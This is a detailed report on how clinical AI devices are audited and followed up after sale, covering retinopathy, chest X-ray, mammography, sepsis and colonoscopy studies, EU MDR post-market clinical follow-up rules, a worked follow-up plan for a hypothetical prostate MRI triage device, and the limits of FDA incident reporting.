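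About once a quarter, the researchers drew photographs at random. Three US ophthalmologists graded each one for diabetic retinopathy, and the audit kept only those on which all three reached a consensus. For severe disease, ARDA's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also leads to a referral, so every patient with severe disease in the sample would have seen a specialist.

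ARDA referred all 146 patients with severe disease in the sample, which Brant and colleagues report as a miss rate of 0%. They estimate that the software has led to the referral of at least 22,200 people with severe disease. With only 146 cases, the true miss rate could be up to about 2%, which would be roughly 450 people in a group of 22,200. The software failed to refer about 15 of the 398 patients with sight-threatening disease, a wider category that includes swelling at the centre of the retina.

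Random sampling gave patients whom the software cleared the same chance of selection as those it flagged, an advantage that DERM's early figures lacked. The consensus rule reduces this advantage, because photographs that experts disagree on are probably harder for software too, and excluding them is likely to overstate its accuracy. The graders also had only the photographs to work from, so they could not detect disease at the edge of the retina outside the picture. They had to infer swelling from fatty deposits because the clinics had no scanner that measures it directly.

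The sample was too small to follow performance over time. It yielded about eight severe cases a quarter, so even if sensitivity had dropped to 80% for three months, the reviewers would have expected to find fewer than two missed cases. The pooled result shows that ARDA performed well on average over four and a half years, but only a much larger or longer decline would have visibly lowered that average.

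ARDA also rejected 20.9% of photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. It rejected about a third of photographs from people over 60. Patients whose photographs are rejected get a referral, so the rejections do not count as misses, but they send healthy people to busy eye clinics. An audit that reports only sensitivity and specificity on gradable images leaves out these unnecessary referrals.

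ARDA's results also do not apply to its competitors. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several algorithms in India and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7%.

### ChestLink and the end of routine discrepancy checks

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal, and radiologists report the rest. It was the first product to receive a European CE mark for doing this autonomously. Oxipit says hospitals introduce it in stages. They first run the software on past X-rays to see how many it could have reported. Radiologists then check its reports on new patients before it reports alone.

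The staged approach provides a baseline because radiologists read every X-ray that ChestLink calls normal during the supervised stage, so the hospital learns how often they disagree with the software. The hospital stops getting this information once the software reports alone. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that radiology departments usually check quality through discrepancy audits, which compare one reader's report with another's, and that an autonomous report has no second report to compare it with. They recommend that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software has called normal. Incident reports alone would probably not be enough, because staff report few problems with devices.

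Nash and colleagues cite no audit of ChestLink's reports from live autonomous use. The studies they do cite cover several products and found sensitivities above 99% for abnormal X-rays when researchers set the threshold for autonomous reporting, with specificities between 28% and 67%. In a hospital with 700 normal and 300 abnormal X-rays, software with 99% sensitivity and a specificity in that range would report between 196 and 469 of the normal X-rays on its own, along with three abnormal ones. A random check of 20 of those reports would usually miss all three.

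An auditor would also have to decide what "normal" means. Some studies count an X-ray with a harmless old change as normal and others do not, so two audits of the same reports could produce different error rates. A report can also describe the image correctly and still be bad. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear. Reviewers who see only the image would miss that kind of error.

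British hospitals cannot yet use ChestLink in this way because UK radiation rules require a human operator to sign off each report. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which only 5% of respondents supported autonomous AI in radiology.

### A mammography upgrade in Scotland

De Vries and colleagues (2023) found the tripled recall rate described earlier by running a commercial AI system on three years of stored mammograms from a Scottish screening service. The system had played no part in the care of the nearly 56,000 women screened, so the researchers could count how many it would have recalled and compare this with what had happened to them.

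Before the upgrade became a factor, the AI would have recalled about 48% of women at the manufacturer's preset threshold, while the service itself had recalled 5%. Adjusting the threshold to local images lowered the AI's rate to 13%. The upgrade then shifted the rate, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. With those thresholds, the AI would have recalled 91% of the women whose cancers the service had found at screening and 34% of those with interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

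De Vries and colleagues recommended validating thresholds at each new site and monitoring the AI afterwards. The problem has since recurred with another product, Google's mammography AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial installation at 12 sites, where the AI processed 9,266 cases without influencing care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the team had to recalibrate the threshold.

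In both cases, researchers found the shift while the AI was not affecting patients' care. A service could do the same by running the AI for a short time after any upgrade without using its results in care. If the AI normally flags 4% of women, 200 scans should produce about 8 flags, or about 24 if the rate tripled. This check doesn't need biopsy results, but someone has to tell the people who run the AI that the machine has changed.

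### The Epic sepsis model

The electronic health record company Epic built its sepsis model into its software to warn staff of patients likely to develop the condition. In the evaluation mentioned earlier, Wong and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They identified sepsis cases from clinical signs, treatment and diagnosis codes in the records, and compared them with the scores the model had produced.

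The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. Part of the gap came from timing. When the researchers also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUROC rose into Epic's range. Those later scores can identify patients with sepsis well, but they come too late to warn of its onset.

Successful treatment cannot plausibly explain this result, though in principle it could make such a model look worse than it is, as in the earlier example of deteriorating patients. For every 100 patients who developed sepsis, the model had flagged 33 and missed 67, and it had raised alerts for about 275 patients in total. If its real sensitivity had been 80%, about 268 of those 275 would have developed sepsis without treatment, and treatment would have had to prevent it in 235 of them.

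Epic disputed the findings and argued that hospitals need to tune the model before use. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Relying on antibiotic orders had been a weakness because a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection.

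Michigan's evaluation used scores and diagnoses already in the hospital's records, so it needed no new tests on patients. Any of the hundreds of hospitals with the model could have made a similar comparison earlier.

### What each audit design misses

The audits differ mainly in which cases reviewers look at again. To compare them, suppose the disease in the earlier hospital example is cancer. The device clears 8,920 of 10,000 patients, and 10 of those cleared have cancer. Suppose that experts re-examining the images would recognise 6 of the 10 cancers, that an ordinary reader working independently would have noticed 4, and that 3 of the 10 patients return with symptoms within six months.

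| Design | Closest example | Missed cancers found, of 10 | Errors it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts regrade every case | Second reading of DERM's cases | 6 | Cancers that nobody can see in the image |
| Experts regrade a random 5% | The ARDA audit | 0.3 on average | The same, and most visible misses outside the sample |
| Experts review only disagreements between device and reader | Breast screening in South Birmingham | 4 | Cancers that both the device and the reader overlooked |
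| Reviewers wait for patients to return | DERM's search for repeat visits | 3 in six months | Slow-growing cancers, patients who go elsewhere, and all false alarms |

Regrading every case finds the most errors a reader can see, but it takes readers as much work as having no device. Readers should also not know the device's answer. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk study, the second readers saw only cases that DERM had cleared, so they knew its answer before they looked. Mixing in some cases that DERM had flagged would have hidden its answer.

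As explained earlier, random sampling finds few individual misses, but it is the only cheap design whose results reviewers can extend to all patients without guessing how the unreviewed cases differ. Shojaei and colleagues propose random checks of this kind for the prostate software.

Reviewing disagreements makes better use of experts' time when a clinician already reads every case. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, ran an AI system silently beside the usual two readers for eight months. They reviewed cases that the AI, the readers or both had flagged. Women whom neither flagged had no further review. The human readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had breast cancer. This design does not work for an autonomous device, because there is no clinician's reading to compare with the device's.

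Waiting for patients to return is the only one of the four methods that can find a cancer invisible in the original image. It works much better if reviewers search beyond their own hospital. NICE names England's national cancer registration service as a possible source of data, and a manufacturer could match everyone its device had discharged against the register to find patients diagnosed anywhere in the country. The search would need to run for years, and it could not show whether a cancer was already present when the device cleared the patient. For DERM, Thomas and colleagues have a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert re-examine the original images to judge this.

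A hospital that can run only two audit designs should probably combine a random sample with a registry search. The sample gives an early estimate of visible errors, and the registry search later adds errors that no reader could have seen.

### Device, patients or clinic

Even an audit that counts errors correctly may not show why the count changed. Between DERM's two versions, specificity for benign lesions rose from 49% to 73% in Birmingham. The new algorithm is the most likely reason, since specificity also rose in West Suffolk, but the recorded cancer rate also halved and the patients may have differed. Skin Analytics could isolate the algorithm's effect by running both versions on the same stored photographs. De Vries and colleagues could rule out a change in the algorithm because they ran one unchanged AI on images from before and after the upgrade.

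Stored images cannot show which effects come from the device and which come from the clinic using it. At the four sites in the government-commissioned evaluation, staff described a transformation in capacity, but the evaluators could not tell how much of it came from DERM and how much from teledermatology, in which specialists assess photographs remotely. They could not obtain detailed figures on the existing pathways for a direct comparison.

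Comparisons between pathways have a similar weakness. In the autonomous study from October 2026, 26% to 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care. DERM may have spared people unnecessary biopsies, but the two groups may also have differed before anyone examined them, because DERM cannot assess large or ulcerated lesions and 14% of patients did not consent to an autonomous decision. The company's claim that DERM performs at least as well as a dermatologist in person calls for the same caution, because it relies on *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, in which the consultancy Edge Health compared DERM's results with published studies of dermatologists who had seen other patients.

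NICE suggests two study designs. One follows similar patients at hospitals with and without DERM and adjusts for known differences between them. The other compares the same hospital before and after it introduces DERM. This removes fixed differences between hospitals, but anything else that changed at the time, such as a new clinic or a rise in referrals, could also affect the result.

Carson, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, used a stronger form of the second design, an interrupted time series, at 24 NHS trusts. This method establishes a trend from many measurements before a change, then tests whether later results depart from it. They found that after AI triage began, the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis fell at some trusts and rose at others, with no consistent improvement.

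This is consistent with DERM's accuracy figures. A trust can discharge a third of its patients at once and still keep the rest waiting if it has too few surgeons to take biopsies or pathologists to read them. Good sensitivity and specificity are therefore not evidence of shorter waits, which were a main reason for buying the software. The roll-out in South East England could provide better evidence if its 18 trusts started in random order, because the trusts that had not yet started would show what was happening without DERM.

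## Post-market clinical follow-up: its rules, methods and findings

Regrading images cannot measure shorter waits or earlier diagnoses, because these occur after the device has analysed the images. Measuring them requires following patients, often for years. EU law makes the manufacturer responsible for this post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF), under rules in Part B of Annex XIV to the MDR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (text of 2020).

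### What Annex XIV requires

PMCF continuously updates the clinical evaluation, the manufacturer's assessment of all clinical data on its device, favourable or not. The manufacturer must "proactively collect and evaluate clinical data" from the device's use in people. This requirement is stricter than the directive that the MDR replaced. Niemiec (2022), in *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, notes that the directive mentioned post-market surveillance without defining it.

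Annex XIV lists five aims. The examples below apply them to the prostate software described earlier, which clears some MRI scans without a radiologist.

| Aim | Example for the prostate software | Data that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm safety and performance throughout the device's expected lifetime | The share of cleared men later diagnosed with significant cancer stays as low as the manufacturer claimed | Later diagnoses in a cancer registry |
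| Find unknown side-effects and monitor known ones | Cleared men feel reassured and skip later blood tests | Test records and patient surveys |
| Identify emerging risks | Missed cancers become more common in men with metal hip implants, which can distort the images | Later diagnoses, broken down by patient group |
| Check that the balance of benefit and risk is still acceptable | A new type of scan finds more cancers, so the software's misses are harder to justify | Comparisons with current practice |
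| Find systematic misuse or off-label use | Hospitals use the software on men who already have a cancer diagnosis | Referral records and device logs |

The manufacturer must set out its methods in a PMCF plan. General methods include user feedback and literature searches, and specific ones include studies and the use of registers. The plan must justify these methods, state its objectives, refer to the clinical evaluation and the risk management file, consider data on similar devices and give a timetable.

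The manufacturer then analyses the findings in a PMCF evaluation report. If the report confirmed the problem with hip implants, the manufacturer would add the new hazard to the risk management file and reassess in the clinical evaluation whether the device is still acceptable for these men. If it is not, the manufacturer must act, perhaps by changing the instructions so that a radiologist reads their scans. The next PMCF plan could check whether hospitals follow the new instruction and whether it works.

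### The official templates

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) has published a template for each document. The templates are not binding, but notified bodies use them to judge what a manufacturer submits. The *Post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF) Plan Template* (2020), known as MDCG 2020-7, calls for a separate description of each activity, covering what prompted it, which aim it serves and its known limitations. The manufacturer must also justify the sample size, duration, outcomes and comparator, and assess possible sources of bias. The template rules out retrospective surveys that have no statistical rationale.

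It also limits the use of data from similar devices. Such data can show how the state of the art has changed or which harms to look for, but data meant to demonstrate continuing safety and performance should come from the device itself. This matters for AI because two products that read the same scans can make quite different errors.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF) Evaluation Report Template* (2020), or MDCG 2020-8, has manufacturers report all the data from completed activities, positive or negative, and assess its quality. Manufacturers must justify any departure from the PMCF plan, which makes it harder to drop an outcome quietly after seeing the results. They must also state whether the findings require corrective action.

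Neither template has a field for the result that would lead the manufacturer to restrict or withdraw the device. The nearest provision, in Part A of Annex XIV, requires the manufacturer's clinical development plan to describe "potential acceptance criteria" for PMCF. A manufacturer that sets a limit only after seeing the results can find a reason to accept almost any result.

The templates cover all devices and do not mention drift. In *AI Medical Device Software*, Natascha Cuper, a product reviewer at the certification company Kiwa, recommends that PMCF plans for AI include regular checks on up-to-date data and thresholds for retraining. She adds that manufacturers' technical files often describe the AI model as a mere input or component and give too little information about the data behind it. A reviewer who does not know which patients the model was trained on cannot easily tell which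 patients the follow-up should monitor.

### Doing no follow-up, or very little

A manufacturer may omit PMCF if it justifies this in its surveillance plan, and the notified body must assess the justification. Annex XIV does not list acceptable reasons. The case for omitting PMCF is strongest for a simple device whose long-term effects are well known, and weak for AI software, whose performance depends on scanners and patients that can change after sale.

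According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the manufacturer's follow-up plan must include post-market studies if an implantable or class III device reached the market without its own clinical investigation under Article 61(4) of the MDR. The prostate software is in class III, so this requirement could apply to it. Niemiec notes that most AI devices will probably be in class IIa or IIb.

For those devices, the main worry is that a follow-up plan will meet the requirements but produce little evidence. In *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, Hillis, Visser and colleagues (2024) criticise the flexibility of Annex XIV, which requires only that the depth of follow-up be proportionate to the device's purpose and risks. They report that the performance of radiology AI after sale has mostly not been assessed systematically. Studies of one stroke-detection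 product found that it shortened the time to treatment steps, but they came from academic and similar work rather than from regulatory requirements. The paper is a commentary and does not count PMCF studies, many of which manufacturers may never have published.

The breadth of some European claims also makes follow-up harder. Hillis and colleagues describe a chest X-ray product whose European version detects 124 findings, while the FDA had cleared the same algorithm for five. EU law sets no minimum performance figures, and the performance measures it requires depend on what the manufacturer claims. Adequate follow-up of 124 findings, many of them rare, would need a very large number of patients.

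The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the MDR, makes the opposite complaint, that several existing requirements are disproportionate to the devices' actual risks. Both complaints can be correct. A manufacturer can spend heavily on surveys, literature searches and annual reports without learning how many cancers its device misses. Cutting that paperwork would save money and lose little, provided the manufacturer still had to run the one study that could measure those misses.

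### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial shows what such a study can involve. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results for women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

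Interval cancers are a good subject for follow-up because they cannot be identified as such when the mammogram is read. Some are tumours the reader overlooked. Others are new and more aggressive tumours that developed after the mammogram (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, 2026).

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
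|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI-supported screening was no more than 20% higher than without it. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the standard.

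Some press accounts claimed more than the trial established. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval includes a reduction of zero. Researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 with the usual two-sided 5% test.

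The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it needs careful interpretation because sensitivity in this trial is the share of cancers found at screening among all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, these counts imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase in detection that AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports from earlier results.

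AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared between screening rounds. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would have been about 33. Most of the extra cancers would presumably not have been found until the next screening round or later, and some might never have caused symptoms. Early detection can help a woman, but it exposes her to unnecessary treatment if the cancer would never have harmed her. Comparing the two groups at their next screening would help to separate these possibilities, because the AI group should have fewer cancers at that point if AI had merely brought diagnoses forward.

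No individual radiologist could have seen any of this. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would expect about nine interval cancers among those women without AI and about eight with it, and would learn of most of them much later, if at all. MASAI took nearly five years to produce this result, from first enrolment in April 2021 to publication in January 2026.

MASAI was independent research funded by public bodies and a cancer charity, not formal PMCF. The manufacturer could still cite it in a PMCF report, because the data come from its product. The trial does not support clearing mammograms without a radiologist, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups.

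### PRAIM and routine screening in Germany

Routine screening can produce a result sooner. The PRAIM study (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists could choose whether to read each examination with the AI software, which labelled some mammograms as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to pass one it had rated highly suspicious. Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000 versus 38.3).

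A difference of one cancer per 1,000 women is too small for a radiologist to notice in daily work. Because radiologists chose when to use the software, the two groups could have differed before anyone read the mammograms. For example, a radiologist might have preferred the AI for examinations that already looked normal. The detection rate was still 17.6% higher with AI after the researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read each case and for the software's prediction, but this adjustment could not remove differences that nobody recorded.

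PRAIM's 2025 results also cover only detection. In MASAI, screening found 29% more cancers, but interval cancers fell modestly at most, so PRAIM's smaller gain in detection is weak evidence of how many women avoided a late diagnosis. Measuring that would require matching the women to later cancer records.

PRAIM was an observational implementation study co-authored by employees of Vara, the software's manufacturer, so it was not wholly independent. It was not presented as formal PMCF, but a manufacturer could use this kind of study to fulfil the PMCF duty.

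### Colonoscopy after AI

Follow-up can also find harm in patients examined without the device. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

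The researchers suggest that doctors who had grown used to the software's prompts searched less well without them. The 19 doctors averaged 34 of the later examinations each. Over that many examinations, a doctor would have found adenomas in about ten patients at the old rate and about eight at the new one, a difference too small for doctors to notice in their own work.

As in any before-and-after comparison, something else may have changed. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been more hurried in the second. The patients may also have differed. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that affects the chance of having an adenoma. Three months on each side is also too short to show whether detection was already falling or later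 recovered.

Centres that had not yet adopted AI would have made a better control group. The study is best treated as a credible warning, and it needs to be repeated with such a control group.

It was independent research, and a manufacturer's PMCF could easily have missed the effect, because a manufacturer would naturally collect data on examinations that used its device, and those data would not show a decline in examinations done without it. Annex XIV covers unknown side-effects, so a plan for an AI prompt could reasonably include a sample of examinations with the software switched off.

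### Registries, observational studies and trials

Study types differ in how prone they are to confounding, which occurs when something other than the device differs between the groups and affects the result.

| Design | What it detects best | Delay | Confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Rare or late outcomes, including those treated at another hospital | Usually years, because the outcome has to occur and someone has to record it | High if hospitals or patients with the device differ from those without it |
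| Observational study in routine care | Changes in detection, recalls, workload or use | Months for common events | High if staff choose when to use the device, or if other things change over time |
| Randomised trial | Whether the device itself changes outcomes | Years for late outcomes, plus the time to set up the trial | Low at the start, but uneven follow-up can introduce it |

The Medical Device Coordination Group accepts both a manufacturer's own device registry and public registries, if the manufacturer specifies the quantity and quality of data it expects. A manufacturer's registry can record software versions and confidence scores, and linking it to a national cancer registry adds diagnoses made at other hospitals.

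Studies that run a device on old scans are quicker than any of these, but Niemiec argues for a firmer preference for prospective studies in real clinical settings. She cites the cardiologist Eric Topol, who says that retrospective results for medical AI often represent a best case and should not be accepted as definitive proof. Retrospective studies also can't show whether doctors lose skill or patients skip tests once the device is in use. They are still useful for detecting an obvious failure before it reaches patients.

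Researchers can combine randomisation with a registry by assigning patients at random and taking their outcomes from the registry instead of recalling everyone for examination. This greatly reduces confounding and makes it affordable to study large numbers of patients, but the outcomes take just as long to appear.

### A worked plan for an autonomous device

Suppose a manufacturer sells a class III device that triages prostate MRI scans as the software in the earlier examples does. The device and all the numbers are invented, except for one figure. Shojaei and colleagues cite a 12.5% cut in radiologists' workload from this kind of triage, so the plan assumes that the device clears one scan in eight.

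| Element | The plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does automatic clearance lead to more late diagnoses of significant cancer than clearance with a radiologist's check? |
| Patients | Men at 50 hospitals whose scans the device would clear and who agree to take part |
| Comparator | A random half of these men have a radiologist read the scan without seeing the device's answer |
| Main outcome | Significant prostate cancer diagnosed within two years, other than through tests prompted by the original scan |
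| Registry link | The manufacturer's log supplies the version and decision, and the national cancer registry supplies later diagnoses |
| Acceptable difference | Fewer than 5 additional late diagnoses per 1,000 men |
| Sample size | 8,100 men in each group |
| Subgroups | Scanner model, age group, ethnicity and previous biopsy |
| Stopping threshold | Hospitals suspend automatic clearance if radiologists' checks lead to 8 or more confirmed cancers in any batch of 1,000 |
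| Timetable | Enrolment to month 31, follow-up to month 55, final report in month 67, with a progress report every year |

The choice of comparator matters most. If the manufacturer compared men the device cleared with men it sent to radiologists, the second group would have far more cancer whatever the device's quality. In this plan, the device classified every man in both groups as low-risk, and the men are randomly assigned to have their scans read by a radiologist or not.

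The plan expects late diagnoses in 10 per 1,000 men after automatic clearance and 9 per 1,000 when a radiologist also reads the scan. With the same error rates as before, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the number of men in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.009 × 0.991) / (0.005 − 0.001)² ≈ 7,300

The denominator is the gap between the acceptable difference and the expected one. A manufacturer that assumed its device was as good as the radiologists, with 10 late diagnoses per 1,000 men in both groups, would calculate that it needed only 4,900 men in each group and would risk an inconclusive result. If one man in ten is lost to follow-up, the plan needs about 8,100 in each group. If one scan in eight is cleared, reaching that number takes about 130,000 scans, or 2.6 years if each hospital scans 1,000 men a year.

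The radiologists' checks also lead to biopsies within weeks, so reviewers can count some of the device's misses long before they appear in the registry. The plan's estimate is 3 confirmed cancers per 1,000 checked scans, compared with one late diagnosis prevented. The first number is higher because, as in MASAI, many cancers found on closer examination would not otherwise have surfaced within two years.

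At the expected rate, a batch of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of reaching the stopping threshold of 8, and the eight batches together have about a 9% chance of at least one false stop. If the rate rose to 10 per 1,000, each batch would have a 78% chance of triggering a stop. A batch takes about four months to fill.

The subgroup checks are much weaker. If 10% of the men were scanned on a particular scanner model, that subgroup would include about 810 men in each group, with perhaps eight late diagnoses in one and seven in the other. The confidence interval would extend about 9 per 1,000 either side of the observed difference, so the study could not rule out a serious problem with that scanner. The manufacturer should state this limitation in the plan, as MDCG 2020-7 recommends, and could test the device on a separate set of verified scans from each scanner model.

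Later care has to be the same in both groups. If family doctors knew that only a machine had cleared a man, they might order more tests and find more cancers in that group. The hospital should therefore send every man the same letter. Before he agrees to take part, it should explain that he could be placed in either group.

The plan should state the harm the study could do to patients. If automatic clearance were just bad enough to reach the limit, about 40 of the 8,100 men would be diagnosed late because nobody had read their scans. The manufacturer would owe them a good reason for starting the study, such as strong accuracy results and a shortage of radiologists that was already delaying other men's diagnoses.

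### When software changes before follow-up ends

The final report would arrive more than five years after the first scan, and few manufacturers would go that long without changing their software. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that MASAI tested Transpara version 1.7.0. A hospital that buys a later version cannot assume that the same results apply to it.

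Even a small change in the software's decisions can matter. Suppose that, of every 1,000 scans a new version of the prostate device clears, the old version would have sent 20 to a radiologist. If 5% of those 20 men have a significant cancer that would surface within two years, the device's rate of late diagnoses rises from 10 to about 10.8 per 1,000. This nearly doubles the expected difference from the radiologists' rate.

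One way to handle software updates during a follow-up study is to freeze the software until the study ends. The results then apply to a single version, but patients may be kept on that version after the manufacturer knows how to improve it. Another way is to add new versions to the study as they appear and record which version is used for each patient. Patients then benefit from updates, but there are fewer patients per version and therefore less statistical power to evaluate each one.

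Reusing the scans is probably the most practical response. Once the registry has supplied later diagnoses, the manufacturer can run a new version on the stored scans and see at once which cancers it would have missed. The two-year wait then applies mainly to the first version. However, the stored scans include none from newer scanners, and when a new version clears a scan that the old one sent to a radiologist, that decision is checked against a different standard. Developers who test on the same scans many times will also start to fit the software to them. Adding a smaller group of new patients can guard against these problems.

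Regulators also have to decide which updates need fresh assessment. Hillis and colleagues note that the MDR has no equivalent of the US predetermined change control plan. Parliament's health committee wants to exempt certain updates from a full repeat of the conformity assessment, according to caleaeuropeana.ro. An exemption would suit a minor correction, but for an update that changes which patients the device clears, a manufacturer should at least have to show results on stored scans with known outcomes.

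### Manufacturers that study their own devices

A manufacturer has a financial interest in the result of its PMCF, and it also chooses the question, the comparator and the limit. It could get a favourable result without falsifying anything, for example by following patients for six months instead of two years or by leaving out the scans that are hardest to read. Several of the audits described earlier had authors from the company whose product they assessed.

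The main argument for leaving the duty with manufacturers is that they profit from the device and should pay for the evidence. They also hold the logs, version histories and technical knowledge that outsiders lack. If public bodies had to pay for every study, many devices would probably never be studied. Independent research may also miss the right question, since academic researchers choose topics for their own reasons and may never study an unexciting but widely used product.

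The MDR requires the manufacturer to include unfavourable data in its clinical evaluation, and the notified body assesses both the PMCF plan and how the manufacturer carries it out. But the notified body is usually a private company that the manufacturer chooses and pays. The PMCF evaluation report goes into the technical documentation, which the public cannot normally read. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices, so for most AI software an outsider may be unable to tell whether follow-up found a problem.

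The study could be more independent even if the manufacturer keeps paying for it. The manufacturer could publish the plan before enrolment begins and give an outside committee the power to apply the stopping threshold. In the worked plan, registry staff rather than company employees determine the main outcome, and university statisticians could do the final analysis. The manufacturer would still choose the study question, so the notified body would need to ask whether the study could reveal the most serious likely failure.

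The revision of the MDR could make post-market follow-up more important. Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity* reports that devices with breakthrough or orphan status (the latter for conditions affecting fewer than 12,000 people a year in the EU) could be certified on limited pre-market data if their manufacturers commit to follow-up. Experience with medicines shows the risk of relying on such commitments. Hillis and colleagues note that for many drugs given early approval of this kind, the confirmatory trials were never completed or did not confirm a benefit.

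A deadline could counter this. The proposal would abolish the general five-year limit on certificates, but according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, a notified body could still set an expiry date in exceptional cases, such as when approval depends on PMCF. A manufacturer that would lose its certificate without the study has a strong reason to finish on time. To guard against bias, the notified body would also have to define an acceptable result before the first patient enrols.

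## Incident reports, recalls and surveys of practice

Incident reports can reveal problems that the manufacturer did not anticipate when it designed its follow-up study, but only if someone notices them and connects them with the device. In the United States, manufacturers, hospitals and importers send these reports to the FDA, which publishes them in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database.

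### How a report reaches MAUDE

A problem usually has to pass through five stages:

1. A patient comes to harm, or the device visibly goes wrong.
2. A clinician or patient suspects the device.
3. Someone tells the manufacturer. (Clinicians can also report to the FDA directly.)
4. The manufacturer decides whether the law requires a report.
5. The manufacturer files a report and classes the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death.

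A pump failure passes through these stages easily, but a missed cancer can drop out at any of them. The harm may appear years later at another hospital, where the diagnosing doctor has no particular reason to ask which software read the earlier scan. If someone asks, the manufacturer can reply that the specification allows for some misses, so this one was an expected error and not a malfunction.

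*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for devices that give probabilities. If a device puts a patient's chance of disease at 80% and the patient is healthy, nobody can call that a malfunction, because one in five patients given that score should be healthy. Poor calibration shows up only across a group of patients, whereas each MAUDE report covers a single event.

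Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the earlier hospital example half of the missed diagnoses come to light, clinicians connect one in five of those with the software, and the manufacturer judges half of those to be malfunctions. Only one missed diagnosis in 20 would then lead to a report. The 10 misses a year before the fall in sensitivity would produce an average of one report every two years, and the 20 misses a year after it would produce an average of one a year. The hospital would have a 39% chance of filing at least one report in a year before the fall and a 37% chance of filing none in a year after it.

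Fifty such hospitals would file about 25 reports a year before the fall and 50 after it, a clear difference if their reporting habits stay the same. But the count would also double if a news story made clinicians twice as likely to suspect the software.

Missed diagnoses are occasionally reported. Babic and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a software-based analysis of the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan led doctors to recognise the earlier result as a false negative. The connection was unusually easy to make because the symptoms involved the same organ as a recent test. HeartFlow's investigation attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software, but MAUDE still lists the event as an injury.

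### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 among 823 AI devices. Two products, a bioMérieux laboratory instrument that identifies microbes (319 reports) and DarioHealth's home glucose meter (275), account for 63% of the reports. A reviewer can learn little from either about software that reads scans, which is by far the largest group of AI devices.

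The paper's text gives an even higher concentration, with more than 98% of reports coming from fewer than five devices, but its table does not support this. The four product codes with the most reports account for 776 of the 943 reports (82%), and the top four devices cannot account for more than that because one code can cover several devices.

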